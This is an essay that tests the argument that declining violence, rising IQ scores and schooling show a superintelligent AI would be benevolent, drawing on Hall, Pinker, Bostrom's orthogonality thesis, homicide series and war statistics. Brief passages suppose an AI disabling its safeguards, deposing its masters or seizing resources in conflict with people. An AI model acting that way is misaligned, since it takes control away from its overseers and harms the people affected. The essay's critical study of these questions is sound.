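# Human intelligence, education and declining violence as evidence for benevolent AI

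## What is the argument, and who made it?

Some writers on artificial intelligence have argued that machines far more intelligent than people would also be kinder. Their evidence is that killing seems to have become rarer over the centuries while schooling spread and intelligence test scores rose, and that people with higher scores seem to commit fewer crimes. They reason that if intelligence made people gentler, more of it should make a machine gentler still. The argument developed in books, essays and online forums between about 2007 and 2014, and people still make it.

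Intelligence here means the ability to reach goals by reasoning and learning. Psychologists measure it in people with IQ tests, which include problems such as completing patterns, defining words and remembering numbers. The average score is 100, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. A superintelligence would be a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. Benevolence is a stable tendency to protect and promote the interests of others, including those who cannot repay kindness or punish harm. It requires more than an absence of violence, because someone who is peaceful only when the police are nearby may have no benevolence at all.

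### Hall's virtuous machines

The fullest early statement of the argument is J. Storrs Hall's *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. Hall, a computer scientist, was responding to the fear that an AI able to rewrite itself would remove any conscience its makers had given it. His answer draws partly on game theory, the mathematics of how agents with different interests deal with one another, and partly on observations of people.

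He states as fact, without giving a figure, that criminality falls steeply as IQ rises. He considers the suave jewel thief of films a myth and says that nearly all career criminals are both poor and less intelligent. He argues that lying, cheating and stealing benefit a person only in the very short run, and that smarter people are more likely to see this and live accordingly.

Hall then makes a similar point about whole countries, using a World Bank survey from 2006. Wealth per head was $439,063 in high-income countries and $7,532 in low-income ones. Natural resources such as farmland made up 26 percent of that wealth in the poor countries and only 2 percent in the rich ones. Most of the rich countries' wealth was intangible. Roughly half of this intangible wealth was the education and skills of the population, and the other half was the value of institutions such as the rule of law. Hall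 reads the figures as a sign that honesty benefits a society as well as a person.

Hall's largest claim is that people "have gotten better" mostly because they "have gotten smarter". On his account, people forty thousand years ago lived in tribes of a few hundred and fought one another more or less constantly, and their descendants now live in near peace in societies that span a continent. He argues that the improvement must have come from ideas, because the genes behind the human moral sense have hardly changed in that time.

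Hall uses "smarter" in two senses. When he writes about crime, he means the individual trait that IQ tests measure. When he writes about forty thousand years of history, he means knowledge accumulated over many generations, including both ethics and science. Whether a person inherits that knowledge can depend more on when they are born than on their IQ. Evidence about IQ and crime therefore does little to support the claim about history, and a machine might have a great deal of one kind of smartness without the other. Hall would probably reply that an AI would have both, since he expects AIs to consist entirely of human ideas, and to read all of moral philosophy and understand it better than people do. But understanding a moral argument may not make an AI care about it.

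Hall thinks AIs "stand a very good chance" of being better moral creatures than people, if people build them with care. That is a much weaker claim than his slogan "Intelligence Is Good", which heads the passage on crime. He calls an AI without a conscience a superhuman psychopath and thinks somebody will almost certainly build one. He writes that corporate AIs will probably start out aggressive and selfish, and that military ones will have equally disturbing motives. He also worries that some AIs could be so much stronger than others that the pressure to trade favours would disappear. He advises designers to make the machines nice from the start, unlike human infants, and to choose traits that a self-improving machine would have reason to keep, such as a knowledge of economics and the ability to make promises others can trust.

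### The argument in four premises

Hall never sets out his reasoning in steps, but it has four premises, and evidence can help answer the questions each one raises.

1. Violence fell as people became more intelligent and better educated. Two matters of history decide this: whether violence has in fact declined, and whether the decline tracked the rise in test scores and schooling closely enough to suggest a link.
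2. More intelligent people are less violent and more cooperative than less intelligent people of the same time and place. Researchers can check the part about violence by setting criminal records against test scores, and the part about cooperation with games that volunteers play for money.
3. Intelligence and education caused these differences. A good test is a change that the people affected did not choose, such as a law that kept one year's children in school longer than the children a year ahead of them.
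4. The same cause would act in machines. This depends on why intelligence restrains people at all, and whether those reasons would bind a mind much stronger than everyone around it. The way intelligent societies have treated people and animals who could not fight back bears on it too, as does the general question of when a pattern found among humans carries over to other minds. So does the conduct of AI systems as they become more capable.

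From these it would follow that a superintelligent machine would probably be benevolent.

The step from the second premise to the third goes from correlation to cause, and it is easy to take without noticing. Two things correlate when they tend to change together, and the correlation is negative when one goes down as the other goes up. A correlation doesn't show what causes the change. Hall, for example, describes career criminals as poor as well as less intelligent. Poverty might lower a child's test scores, through bad schools and bad health, and separately make the adult more likely to steal. It would then be a confounder, a third factor that affects both of the things being compared and makes one look like the cause of the other. The World Bank figures have the same problem. Wealth, schooling and working courts tend to occur together, and the figures don't show whether one of them causes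 the others. Peace can also lead to more schooling, because a country at peace finds it easier to keep its schools open.

The fourth premise has drawn the most criticism from people who study AI risk. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, examined the main ways intelligence might lead to good conduct and found none that designers could rely on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the underlying objection its usual name, the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as the axes of a graph, which are orthogonal, or at right angles, so a move along one implies no move along the other. One of his examples is a very intelligent machine whose only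 final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

If the thesis is right, the first three premises could all be true and still tell us only about human beings. It is a claim about what is possible, though, and Hall's argument is about what is likely. Someone could accept that a brilliant sand-counter might exist and still expect most machines that people actually build to turn out well. (A few philosophers hold that a superintelligence would have to be moral by necessity, a view that Dung examines in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, but that argument does not rest on the human record.)

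### Three uses of one body of evidence

Hall wrote four years before Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) made the decline of violence a famous claim. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, collected figures on war, murder, torture and much else, and argued that nearly all of them had fallen over the long run. Pinker's book gave people interested in AI much more evidence than Hall's few paragraphs had, and they used it to support quite different conclusions.

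Some people went on using the argument as Hall had. In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of advanced AI, began an exchange with Ben Goertzel, chairman of the AI company Novamente. It appeared on the forum LessWrong as the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). Goertzel doubted that a very intelligent machine would pursue just any goal. He thought it would be stupid, and somehow out of harmony with the cosmos, to want to rearrange every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse, though he admitted that this was an intuition. Goertzel did not appeal to the human record, but a reader did in the comments. Citing Hall's book, the commenter wrote that smarter beings tend to be kinder, and gave four grounds: game theory, comparisons between animal species, comparisons among living people, and moral progress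 over history. The discussion also touched on the army of Genghis Khan, whose soldiers cooperated very well with one another, and the commenter replied that this was not the bigger picture. The example is still a difficulty for the argument, because cooperation inside a group can make the group more dangerous to everyone outside it, and people worried about AI have the position of the outsiders in mind.

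Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, used the decline of violence differently in a December 2014 essay. He expected conflicts between groups of people who would each have AI to help them, and he took some comfort from Pinker's figures. Because the motives in these conflicts would be human, his reassurance does not depend on whether intelligence would make a machine gentler, and so does not need the fourth premise. It does assume that the decline will continue once the people who still want to fight have much better tools.

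The evidence came up in a third way on LessWrong in 2013. In *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, Muehlhauser asked whether the people who run governments and companies could manage the arrival of human-level AI without special efforts by outsiders. He sketched a hopeful argument that visible warning signs would probably come before such AI, that elites who saw them would probably take precautions, and that the precautions would probably be enough. He did not find it very comforting because, he wrote, elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and he put the chance of no visible signals at more than 10 percent.

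In the comments, Muehlhauser collected passages from books that might bear on how policy-makers would cope with AI, and he found more in *Better Angels* than he could keep up with. One passage, about intelligence and cooperation, was relevant to his question because if people reason better than they used to, perhaps their leaders do too. One reader made almost the same point, saying that powerful people tend to be the most rational and that this was much truer than it had been in 1950. Another replied that power shows a talent for gaining a reputation in one's own field, which is poor evidence of the judgement that AI would require.

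Muehlhauser credited the basic structure of the argument for hope to Carl Shulman, while noting that Shulman did not necessarily endorse the details. Shulman had also co-written the 2010 paper against inferring benevolence from superintelligence. The two positions are compatible, because human institutions could have a fair chance of handling a dangerous technology even if the technology itself is not benevolent.

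### What Pinker concluded

Pinker did not draw Hall's conclusion in 2015, when the website Edge asked a large group of scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. This seems surprising, because in *Better Angels* he had proposed that better abstract reasoning helped to make people less violent and widened their moral concern. He called this idea the moral Flynn effect, after the rise in average test scores during the twentieth century.

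Pinker (2015) wrote in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". This is very close to the orthogonality thesis. He was nonetheless calm about AI, and compared fears of computers running amok to the Y2K bug, the date-handling fault that many people expected to cripple the world's computers in 2000.

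He argued that engineers would build in safeguards, with the same common sense that went into table saws and space heaters, and that progress was slow enough for people to correct mistakes at every stage. He also argued that a machine would not want to disable its safeguards or depose its masters, because the urge to dominate is a product of natural selection in one species of primate. Writers of AI dystopias, he said, had projected "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence in general. His answer does not mention the decline of violence.

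Pinker's position is consistent with his book. Reasoning may well have made people less violent by building on motives they already had, such as sympathy for others and a strong interest in not getting killed. In a machine that lacked both, reasoning would have no such motives to build on. Pinker's view of goals also implies that a machine would not inherit human sympathy any more than it would inherit the human appetite for power, and would have only the goals its makers managed to give it. His position therefore depends heavily on the safeguards and on slow progress, and AI has since advanced much faster than he expected.

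Hall had already rejected this line of thought in 2007, when he named Pinker among the commentators who held that AIs would lack the baser human instincts and so would need no moral restraints. Hall replied that a company or an army could program such instincts in. He also argued that, even without these instincts, if two agents have different goals and could both use the same resource, each will serve its own goals better by controlling that resource. A machine with no desire to dominate could therefore still come into conflict with people over land or electricity. Both men were optimistic about AI, but Pinker's optimism relied on AIs lacking dangerous motives. Hall did not expect that, and based his optimism instead on a connection between intelligence and goodness that Pinker denied.

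### Later versions

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson revived the argument in March 2023, while he was working on safety at OpenAI. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he argues that education has, on the whole, both helped people achieve their goals and "improved their goals". He credits it with wider circles of empathy, the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. Anyone who believes this, he says, cannot accept the orthogonality thesis in the form that matters in practice. He grants that a superintelligence devoted to paperclips could exist, but denies that one would come about easily. He half-jokingly offers the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" as a replacement for orthogonality.

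His inference is too quick. Education may improve people's goals because of what humans are like to begin with, so it may not do the same for everything that learns. His favourite example is the Second World War, which he calls a civilization-scale test of the orthogonality thesis. He says the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted the smarter people. The winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union, which casts doubt on that description. Even if he is right about the war, the example shows morality attracting intelligent people, while his argument needs intelligence to make people moral.

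In *Solace* (2025), Alan D. Thompson, who advised the families of gifted children before turning to AI, went further than Hall or Aaronson. He wrote that smarter people tend to be kinder, and that people should therefore take comfort in the approach of superintelligence. His human evidence is mostly about children with very high IQs, who defend classmates from teasing, worry about world hunger and do well on tests of moral reasoning. He compares their scores on one such test with those of language models, and finds that GPT-4 did better than the gifted children he lists. But the test measures how a person or a program reasons about a dilemma on paper, and a dishonest person might also do well on it.

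## Has violence declined?

Hall, Aaronson and the others who made this argument assumed that people have become less violent. The evidence for that is better for some kinds of violence than for others. Historians can estimate murder rates in parts of Europe from the thirteenth century onward, and they usually know when a country outlawed slavery or torture. Deaths in war are harder to count and even harder to interpret, because a handful of wars account for most of them. For the time before states existed, the only evidence is skeletons and anthropologists' reports on more recent stateless peoples.

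### Murder

*Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner, 2003) provides the longest series, compiling about 390 local estimates of European homicide rates from more than ninety publications. Before national statistics existed, officials recorded killings mainly in coroners' reports on bodies, court rolls of people on trial, and registers of suspects whom a town had banished. Historians count the killings in these records and divide by the population. In 1278, for example, royal judges in London reviewed 145 homicides from the previous 25 years, or about six a year. In a city of perhaps 40,000 people, that is about 15 per 100,000 a year.

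Eisner's averages for Europe are as follows.

| Period | Homicides per 100,000 people a year | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 13th and 14th centuries | 32 | 76 |
| 15th century | 41 | 25 |
| 16th century | 19 | 76 |
| 17th century | 11 | 107 |
| 18th century | 3.2 | 65 |
| 19th century | 2.6 | mostly national statistics |
| 20th century | 1.4 | national statistics |

Pinker, using Eisner's data, describes a fall in European homicide rates from about 40 per 100,000 people a year in the fourteenth century to 1.3 at the end of the twentieth. Eisner's own averages put the peak in the fifteenth century, based on rather few estimates, but also show a roughly thirtyfold fall.

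Any single medieval homicide figure is hard to trust, partly because courts tried only some of the killers. In late medieval and early modern Amsterdam, perhaps as few as 10 percent of homicides brought a suspect before a judge. Since prosecution improved over time, this gap makes the decline look smaller than it was. Medicine is a more serious concern, because people may now survive stabbings that would once have killed them. In seventeenth-century Castile, about 37 percent of homicide victims died at once and another third within a day, so modern doctors could have saved many of the victims. But even saving half would explain only a twofold fall. Doctors could also do little for the wounded before the late nineteenth century, and most of the decline had happened by then.

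Some historians object to comparing homicide rates across centuries because a killing meant something different to people at the time. Eisner computed one of his rates from the counts of a scholar who had argued at length against doing so. Still, errors of 50 percent in some estimates cannot account for a tenfold to fiftyfold fall that appears in many countries. Research on Swedish towns suggests that recorded assaults rose and fell together with killings, so homicide is probably a fair guide to other serious violence.

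The timing of the decline does not fit well with rising intelligence as the cause. England's homicide rate had already fallen to about 7 per 100,000 people a year in the sixteenth century and 2 in the early eighteenth, long before mass schooling. Sweden's fell later and faster, to 1.3 by 1754, while Italy's was still around 18 in the early nineteenth century. Within Italy, the district of Palermo had a rate of 45.1 in the early 1880s and the district of Milan 3.6. The south was less literate, but it was also more rural and less industrial. Across Europe, rates reached their lowest point around 1950 and then rose for several decades, while intelligence test scores were also rising.

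Eisner finds that killings by elites and fights between men in public places both fell more than killing in general. The best-known explanation comes from the sociologist Norbert Elias, who argued that stronger states and closer economic ties led people to restrain themselves. Others have pointed to the Reformation or to modern individualism. Eisner remarks that most of these theories were developed after the fact, and the homicide series alone is not enough to determine which is right.

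The world homicide rate has continued to fall in recent years. It was 6.9 per 100,000 in 2000, according to a United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime study summarised by Professional Security. The United Nations' *Peace, justice and strong institutions* reports a fall from 5.9 in 2015 to 5.1 in 2024. Rates differ greatly between regions, with 0.9 in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and 19.3 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The Latin American and Caribbean rate is about what Eisner found for Europe in the sixteenth century.

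In the United States, the homicide rate was 4.1 per 100,000 people in 2025, tied with 1955 and 1956 for the lowest since 1900, according to ABC News' *Homicides dropped 18.1% in 2025 to the lowest rate since 1956* (2026). In 2020, homicides had risen by nearly 30 percent in a single year. Adam Gelb, who runs the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank in Washington, said the cause of the latest drop is unclear. A population's intelligence does not change enough in five years to explain swings this large.

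### Cruelty by law

For most of recorded history, governments and churches tortured and enslaved people openly, and large crowds came to watch executions designed to be as painful as possible. Christians killed an estimated 60,000 to 100,000 people as witches, according to Pinker's *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*. Nearly all of these practices are now illegal nearly everywhere. This decline is hard to dispute because showing it doesn't require death counts or assumptions about population.

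The usual objection is that torture and forced labour continue in secret. Pinker answers that a hidden, illegal practice that everyone condemns is very different from one that everybody approves of and the state carries out in public. He is right, but a change in the law is better evidence of what people will openly defend than of how much people suffer. The Nazi and Soviet camps worked people to death on a vast scale in the middle of the twentieth century, although chattel slavery had been illegal in Europe for generations.

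Germany is a particularly hard case, because it was among the best-educated countries in the world. Pinker replies that Germany had a cosmopolitan subculture and a nationalist one that hated it, and that members of the second murdered members of the first. That may be so, but the murderers had gone through the same excellent schools. A list of abolished cruelties also leaves out most of what people have done to animals and to the peoples they conquered, where the record is worse.

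### Before there were states

Pinker estimates that about 15 percent of people in societies without a state died violently. That would be five times the share of twentieth-century deaths from war, genocide and man-made famine combined.

In *Better Angels*, Steven Pinker lists 21 archaeological sites where researchers had looked for signs of violent death, such as arrowheads lodged in bone or skulls broken by a blow. Violent deaths ranged from none to 60 percent of the total and averaged 15 percent. He also includes peoples who lived largely outside state control when anthropologists studied them. Among these, eight hunter-gatherer groups averaged 14 percent, and ten groups that combined hunting with gardening averaged nearly 25 percent.

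Anthropologists have criticized the list itself. R. Brian Ferguson argues in *Pinker's List* (2013) that it consists of cases known for their high casualties and so is weak evidence about prehistory in general. Archaeologists write about massacres, and a cemetery where everyone died of disease is less likely to be included in a survey of war. Douglas Fry, who edited the book in which Ferguson's chapter appeared, points out that the deaths counted for the Aché of Paraguay include people shot by frontier settlers. Those killings are evidence about what happens when a state expands into inhabited land.

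Fry also questions whether the killings amounted to war. He and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 killings in 21 societies of nomadic foragers in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands* (2013). Lone attackers committed more than half of them, and most arose from personal quarrels, family disputes, accidents or the group's execution of one of its own members. One society, the Tiwi of northern Australia, accounted for nearly half the cases. This is good evidence against Hall's belief that early humans lived in constant war. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that they lived violently, since killings in personal quarrels are also violence.

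Differences in population size also make it hard to compare violence in tribes and modern countries. If a raid kills anyone in a band of fifty people, the band loses at least 2 percent of its population. Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt (2017) compared war deaths in small-scale societies and states and found that the share of people killed tends to be smaller in larger populations. If that is right, some of the gap between tribes and modern countries reflects population size, and people in the larger societies are not necessarily any gentler.

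Skeletons also lead researchers to undercount violent deaths, because an arrow through the stomach leaves no mark on bone. The safest reading is that many stateless societies were far more violent than most countries are now, but that nobody knows the average rate of violence across stateless societies.

### Two ways of counting war dead

The ranking of history's worst wars depends on whether one counts total deaths or deaths as a share of the world's population. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) gives a middle estimate of 73 million deaths for the Second World War, or 3.2 percent of the 2.3 billion people then alive. Its middle estimate for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China is 13 million deaths, fewer than a fifth as many, but 5.4 percent of a world population of 240 million.

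Pinker prefers the second measure, the chance that a person alive at a given time would become a victim. He adds that a larger population contains more potential murderers and despots, so something must be restraining them if the number of victims stays level while the population grows. Cirillo and Taleb quote the psychologist Robert Epstein's objection that, on this logic, Pinker ought to be satisfied if two million people die in war in a single year, provided the world's population has grown to nine billion. The total number of deaths matters for judging the harm that war does, but a rate is clearly the better guide to whether people have become less inclined to kill.

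Rates for distant centuries are very uncertain, though. The An Lushan estimate rests on a drop in the number of people recorded in Chinese tax censuses, and Cirillo and Taleb note that the rebellion may also have reduced the number of tax collectors. They think the true toll could be ten times smaller, which would make it about half of one percent of humanity and well below the Second World War in both total deaths and share of world population.

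### The long peace

Since 1945 the great powers have fought no war on the scale of the two world wars. Historians call this the long peace, and statisticians have argued about it more than any other part of Pinker's case.

It is hard to tell whether war has declined because wars vary so much in size. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses the Correlates of War project's standard list of wars between states since 1823. The median war caused 7,900 battle deaths. The Second World War caused 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. The 38 wars on the list since 1946 caused about 3.5 million in total, roughly a fifth of the Second World War's toll.

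The sizes of the larger wars follow a power law, in which the chance that a war kills more than x soldiers is proportional to x to the power −0.53. A tenfold increase in size therefore makes a war only about 3.4 times rarer. By contrast, no one is ten times as tall as the average person. With a tail this heavy, the largest war can outweigh all the others together, so an average taken over decades without such a war may be badly misleading, and those decades do not show that the risk of one is low.

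Cirillo and Taleb tested for a decline using 565 armed conflicts from the past two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. They concentrated on the most destructive conflicts and found no trend in how often these occurred over the past 500 years. The timing was consistent with such wars breaking out at random, with the same probability every year. Their results held when they varied the casualty figures between the lowest and highest estimates, and when they dropped a third of the data. They also estimated that the true average toll of a conflict is at least one and a half times the average in their sample, because the sample is unlikely to contain the worst wars that could happen.

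*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) examines how surprising the period since the Second World War is if nothing has changed. A later chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), describes the method, which counts a war as large if it falls in the top quarter by size, meaning at least 26,625 battle deaths. Between 1940 and 2003 there were five large wars, or one every 12.8 years. In the previous 117 years there were about nineteen, or one every six years. Clauset then simulated many histories, keeping the dates of the wars but drawing their sizes at random from the full list. Periods as quiet as the real one came up often enough that chance could explain the real one. Clauset told Nautilus that the quiet would have to last another 100 to 140 years before this method could show a real change.

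If Clauset's test needs another century of peace to detect a change, it would have found nothing by now even if the world had become much safer in 1945. His result is therefore weak evidence that the long peace is an illusion, though it is a good reason not to treat the peace as proven.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller measured how often states used force against those they could realistically fight. He chose this measure because the number of countries has grown enormously and most pairs, such as Bolivia and Nepal, have no way of fighting each other. Apart from a drop after the Cold War, he found no lasting decline in the use of force, and no sign that wars had become less deadly.

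Other researchers, using different methods, have found a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, looked for the point at which the distribution of battle deaths most likely shifted. They modelled 95 interstate wars of all sizes, whereas earlier work had concentrated on the largest. Their best estimate was 1950, with smaller wars afterwards. The date is not very firm, because an earlier version of the analysis had given 1965, as the Peace Research Institute Oslo recounts in *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, also found a change around 1950, but they found another around 1910, before the world wars. Their result makes the years since 1950 look partly like a recovery from an exceptionally terrible period, which fits badly with a steady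 improvement driven by steadily rising intelligence.

The choice between absolute numbers and rates also matters here. In *On the decline of war*, Spagat and van Weezel repeated Clauset's comparison using battle deaths per 100,000 of world population. According to a review of these tests in the *Hemoclysm Working Paper*, they found a downward shift from 1950 when they used rates, but none when they used absolute numbers. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020), van Weezel estimated the probability that the risk of dying in battle had declined at 0.66 or more, which is some evidence of a decline but well short of establishing it as fact.

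Pinker replies to this kind of criticism that he never made a forecast. He accepts that chance plays a large part in the timing of wars, and says he claims only that large wars "haven't taken place in the recent past". That historical claim is true, but the argument about AI depends on people having become less disposed to fight, and a few quiet decades could be due to luck rather than to any such change.

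The newest of these studies, by Clauset and colleagues, explains how some wars become enormous. It uses yearly death counts for wars between 1946 and 2008, and finds that deaths in any war can grow tenfold or even a hundredfold from one year to the next, and are about equally likely to shrink by as much. Repeated changes of this size turn a few of the many small wars into enormous ones. Civil wars tend to become less deadly once they are very large, but wars between states do not, so even a small war between states has some risk of becoming a catastrophe.

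### The wars of 2025

That finding makes the latest figures more worrying. In June 2026 the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) reported 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946. UCDP counts a conflict as state-based if at least one side is a government and at least 25 people die in battle in the year. Eight of the conflicts were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Thirteen passed 1,000 battle deaths, the most since 1992.

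Uppsala counts about 244,600 deaths from organised violence. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026), PRIO's annual report on the same data, divides them into about 153,000 deaths in state-based conflicts, 14,500 in fights between groups such as drug cartels, and 76,500 in attacks on civilians, most of them in Sudan. The war between Russia and Ukraine, two countries with nearly universal schooling, killed at least 94,700 people.

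PRIO's web page for Rustad's report gives a higher total, "more than 255,000", but the report's summary and PRIO's press release give 245,000. The higher number is probably a mistake, since the three categories add up to about 244,000. Uppsala calls 2025 the second-bloodiest year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994, and PRIO calls it the third-deadliest since 1989 only because it includes 1994 itself. DW reports that the other deadlier year was 2021.

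The 244,600 deaths in 2025 amount to about 3 per 100,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people. Our World in Data puts the total from 1989 to 2025 at about 4.2 million, or some 114,000 a year, so 2025 had more than twice the average number of deaths. *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups*, by Davies, Engström and colleagues, gave a total of 310,000 for 2022, or nearly 4 per 100,000, though the newer rankings imply that Uppsala has since lowered that count. In 1994 the genocide in Rwanda alone, with at least half a million victims, pushed the world rate to about 9 per 100,000.

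The Second World War was far deadlier. Cirillo and Taleb's figure of 73 million deaths over six years comes to more than 500 per 100,000 people a year. Some of those people died of hunger and disease, which Uppsala doesn't count, but the 16.6 million battle deaths alone come to about 120 per 100,000 a year. A year as bad as 2025 can still fit a large decline since the 1940s. But it undercuts the decline that Pinker saw after the Cold War, when he could write at the time that the first decade of this century had fewer war deaths than any of the previous five decades. According to Rustad, more people died in state-based conflicts in the past five years than in the twenty years before them.

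Even the direction of the latest change is uncertain. Uppsala's total rose from 187,000 in 2024, as Bartlett (2026) reports in *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII*. A separate tally by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in *Global trends in armed conflict*, fell slightly, from 249,000 to 238,000. Specialists with satellite pictures and daily news reports cannot agree on whether 2025 was worse than 2024, so a death toll from the year 763 is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

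### Which declines hold up

The fall in European homicide is about as well established as any finding in the history of crime, and so is the end of open, legal torture and slavery. Life in most countries today is also much safer than in many of the stateless societies anthropologists have studied. Murder and organised violence together now kill about 660,000 people a year, roughly one death in a hundred worldwide, so even a prehistoric share of deaths well below Pinker's 15 percent would mean a real improvement.

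The evidence on war supports, at most, the claim that battle deaths per person have probably been lower since about 1950 than in the half-century before. It is still unclear whether the risk of another enormous war has fallen, and the number of conflicts is rising.

The best-established decline is in violence among people who live under the same laws and answer to police and courts. The violence people fear from a superintelligence is closer to war, in which a powerful group attacks outsiders whom no higher authority protects. The human record on war gives much less reason for confidence about AI.

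## Did rising test scores make people less violent?

If rising intelligence made people less violent, intelligence should have risen before violence declined, or at least at the same time. The best evidence that whole populations became more intelligent is the Flynn effect, the rise in average intelligence-test scores across generations in the twentieth century. Pinker's moral Flynn effect is also based on this rise.

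### How the tests hid the rise

Publishers set the average IQ at 100 by trying a new test on a sample of the population. Every generation or so they revise the questions and test a fresh sample, which resets the average to 100, so the published scores don't show a rise in ability. In the early 1980s James Flynn, a philosopher at the University of Otago in New Zealand, noticed that people who took both an old and a new version of a test scored higher on the old one. Their scores on the old version were based on a comparison with an earlier generation, which had answered fewer questions correctly.

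Researchers can also give similar tests to children born in different years. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, used both methods on 1,187 children from around Louisville, Kentucky, who took at least one of three versions of a children's IQ test between 1957 and 1999. Later-born children scored about three points higher per decade. Children scored lower on each newer version, mostly by three to seven points.

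Test scores have risen in most places where researchers have looked. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries between 1909 and 2013. Overall scores rose by 0.28 points a year, or nearly 30 points in total. Scores rose by 0.41 points a year on tests of reasoning that need almost no prior knowledge, and by 0.21 on tests of knowledge and vocabulary.

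By today's standards, the average person of 1910 would have an IQ of about 70, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. That is hard to believe of the people who ran the farms, railways and governments of the time, but it is less strange given the kinds of questions on the tests. In the United States, the largest gains came on problems that involved completing a pattern of abstract figures or saying what two things have in common. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, a modern child answers that both are mammals. Someone in 1900 might have given the true but lower-scoring answer that you use dogs to hunt rabbits.

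Flynn liked to cite the psychologist Alexander Luria, who had questioned illiterate Russian peasants. Luria asked them to suppose that bears are white wherever there is always snow, then asked what colour bears are at the North Pole. They replied that they had seen only brown bears, but might believe an old man who had been there. They could reason well enough about things they knew but would not reason from a premise they had no cause to believe.

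Nobody has settled what caused the gains. Pinker credits longer and better schooling, greater use of symbols in work and leisure, and the spread of scientific thinking into everyday life. By Flynn's count, 3 percent of Americans had mentally demanding jobs in 1900 and 35 percent did in 2000. Other possible causes include better food, less disease, smaller families, less lead in the blood and more practice at taking tests. Schooling cannot be the whole cause, because scores have also risen among children too young to attend school.

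Pietschnig and Voracek found that IQ gains slowed from about 0.72 points a year between the world wars to 0.21 during the Second World War. They suggest hunger and stress as possible reasons, though they did not test this. If they are right, peace may raise intelligence, and the two would be correlated even if intelligence had no effect on peace.

### Which abilities rose

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the general ability behind this pattern *g*. If *g* had risen, scores should have risen most on the tests that reflect it best. But Pietschnig and Voracek found that scores rose least on knowledge and vocabulary tests, which they class as the best measures of *g*. In Louisville, the gains on eight of the eleven parts of the test differed from what a rise in *g* would predict. Scores on several picture puzzles rose more than predicted,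 and vocabulary scores rose less.

The Norwegian armed forces have given young men the same test every year since 1954, with sections on figure patterns, words and mathematics. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that the rise in scores up to 1993 came mostly from the figure patterns, and the later fall mostly from words and mathematics. They doubt that a change in general ability explains either.

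Some researchers call the gains "hollow" for this reason. Giangrande and colleagues disagree, pointing out that iodine deficiency and fetal alcohol exposure also do real damage to the mind that does not closely follow *g*. A more recent meta-analysis from the University of Vienna, *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, covers more than 3,000 score changes up to 2025. Scores changed by between -0.11 and 0.30 points a year, depending on the ability, and some of the change came from the tests no longer measuring quite the same thing. According to the economics website Econlib's review of one of his books, Flynn himself did not mind people saying "smarter" but thought "more modern" was probably better.

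Pinker accepts that general ability did not rise. His claim is only about abstract reasoning, so it is narrower than Hall's claim that people got better because they got smarter.

### From puzzles to morals

In Pinker's account of the moral Flynn effect, modern school and work give people practice in setting aside their own experience and reasoning about hypothetical cases, a habit Luria's peasants lacked. The same skill lets someone in a quarrel see it as a stranger would. From that viewpoint, it is hard to explain why "you must not hurt me" should protect only one's own family or nation. Once people apply the rule to outsiders, they have fewer reasons to attack them. Pinker adds that this works only for reasoners who value their own safety and live among others able to threaten it.

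He also gives a simpler explanation, that people who reason better are less likely to hold the false beliefs many killings have depended on, for instance that Jews poison wells or that gods demand sacrifices.

Pinker illustrates the change with powerful men from earlier generations. Theodore Roosevelt said he believed nine out of ten American Indians were better dead, and Winston Churchill called the people of India beastly. Pinker says that neither man took the mental step of giving other races the consideration he gave his own, whereas today's children learn to take it with a little guidance from adults. But Roosevelt and Churchill were among the ablest people of their time and would surely have done well on a test of abstract reasoning. They lacked an idea that later generations learned at school. The example is therefore better evidence that moral ideas accumulate than that cleverer people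 are kinder.

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, went further in his 2015 *Reason* essay *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?* He noted that Pinker had said only that the idea "is not crazy". Shermer believes that better abstract reasoning has produced better moral reasoning, especially about people who are not relatives or friends. He compares the Golden Rule to a puzzle about mentally rotating a shape, because it requires a person to imagine how an action would feel to someone else. He argues that as people became better at grouping dogs and rabbits as mammals, they also became better at grouping black and white people, or gay and straight people, as human. He expected the death penalty to die out in the 2020s, which now looks very unlikely.

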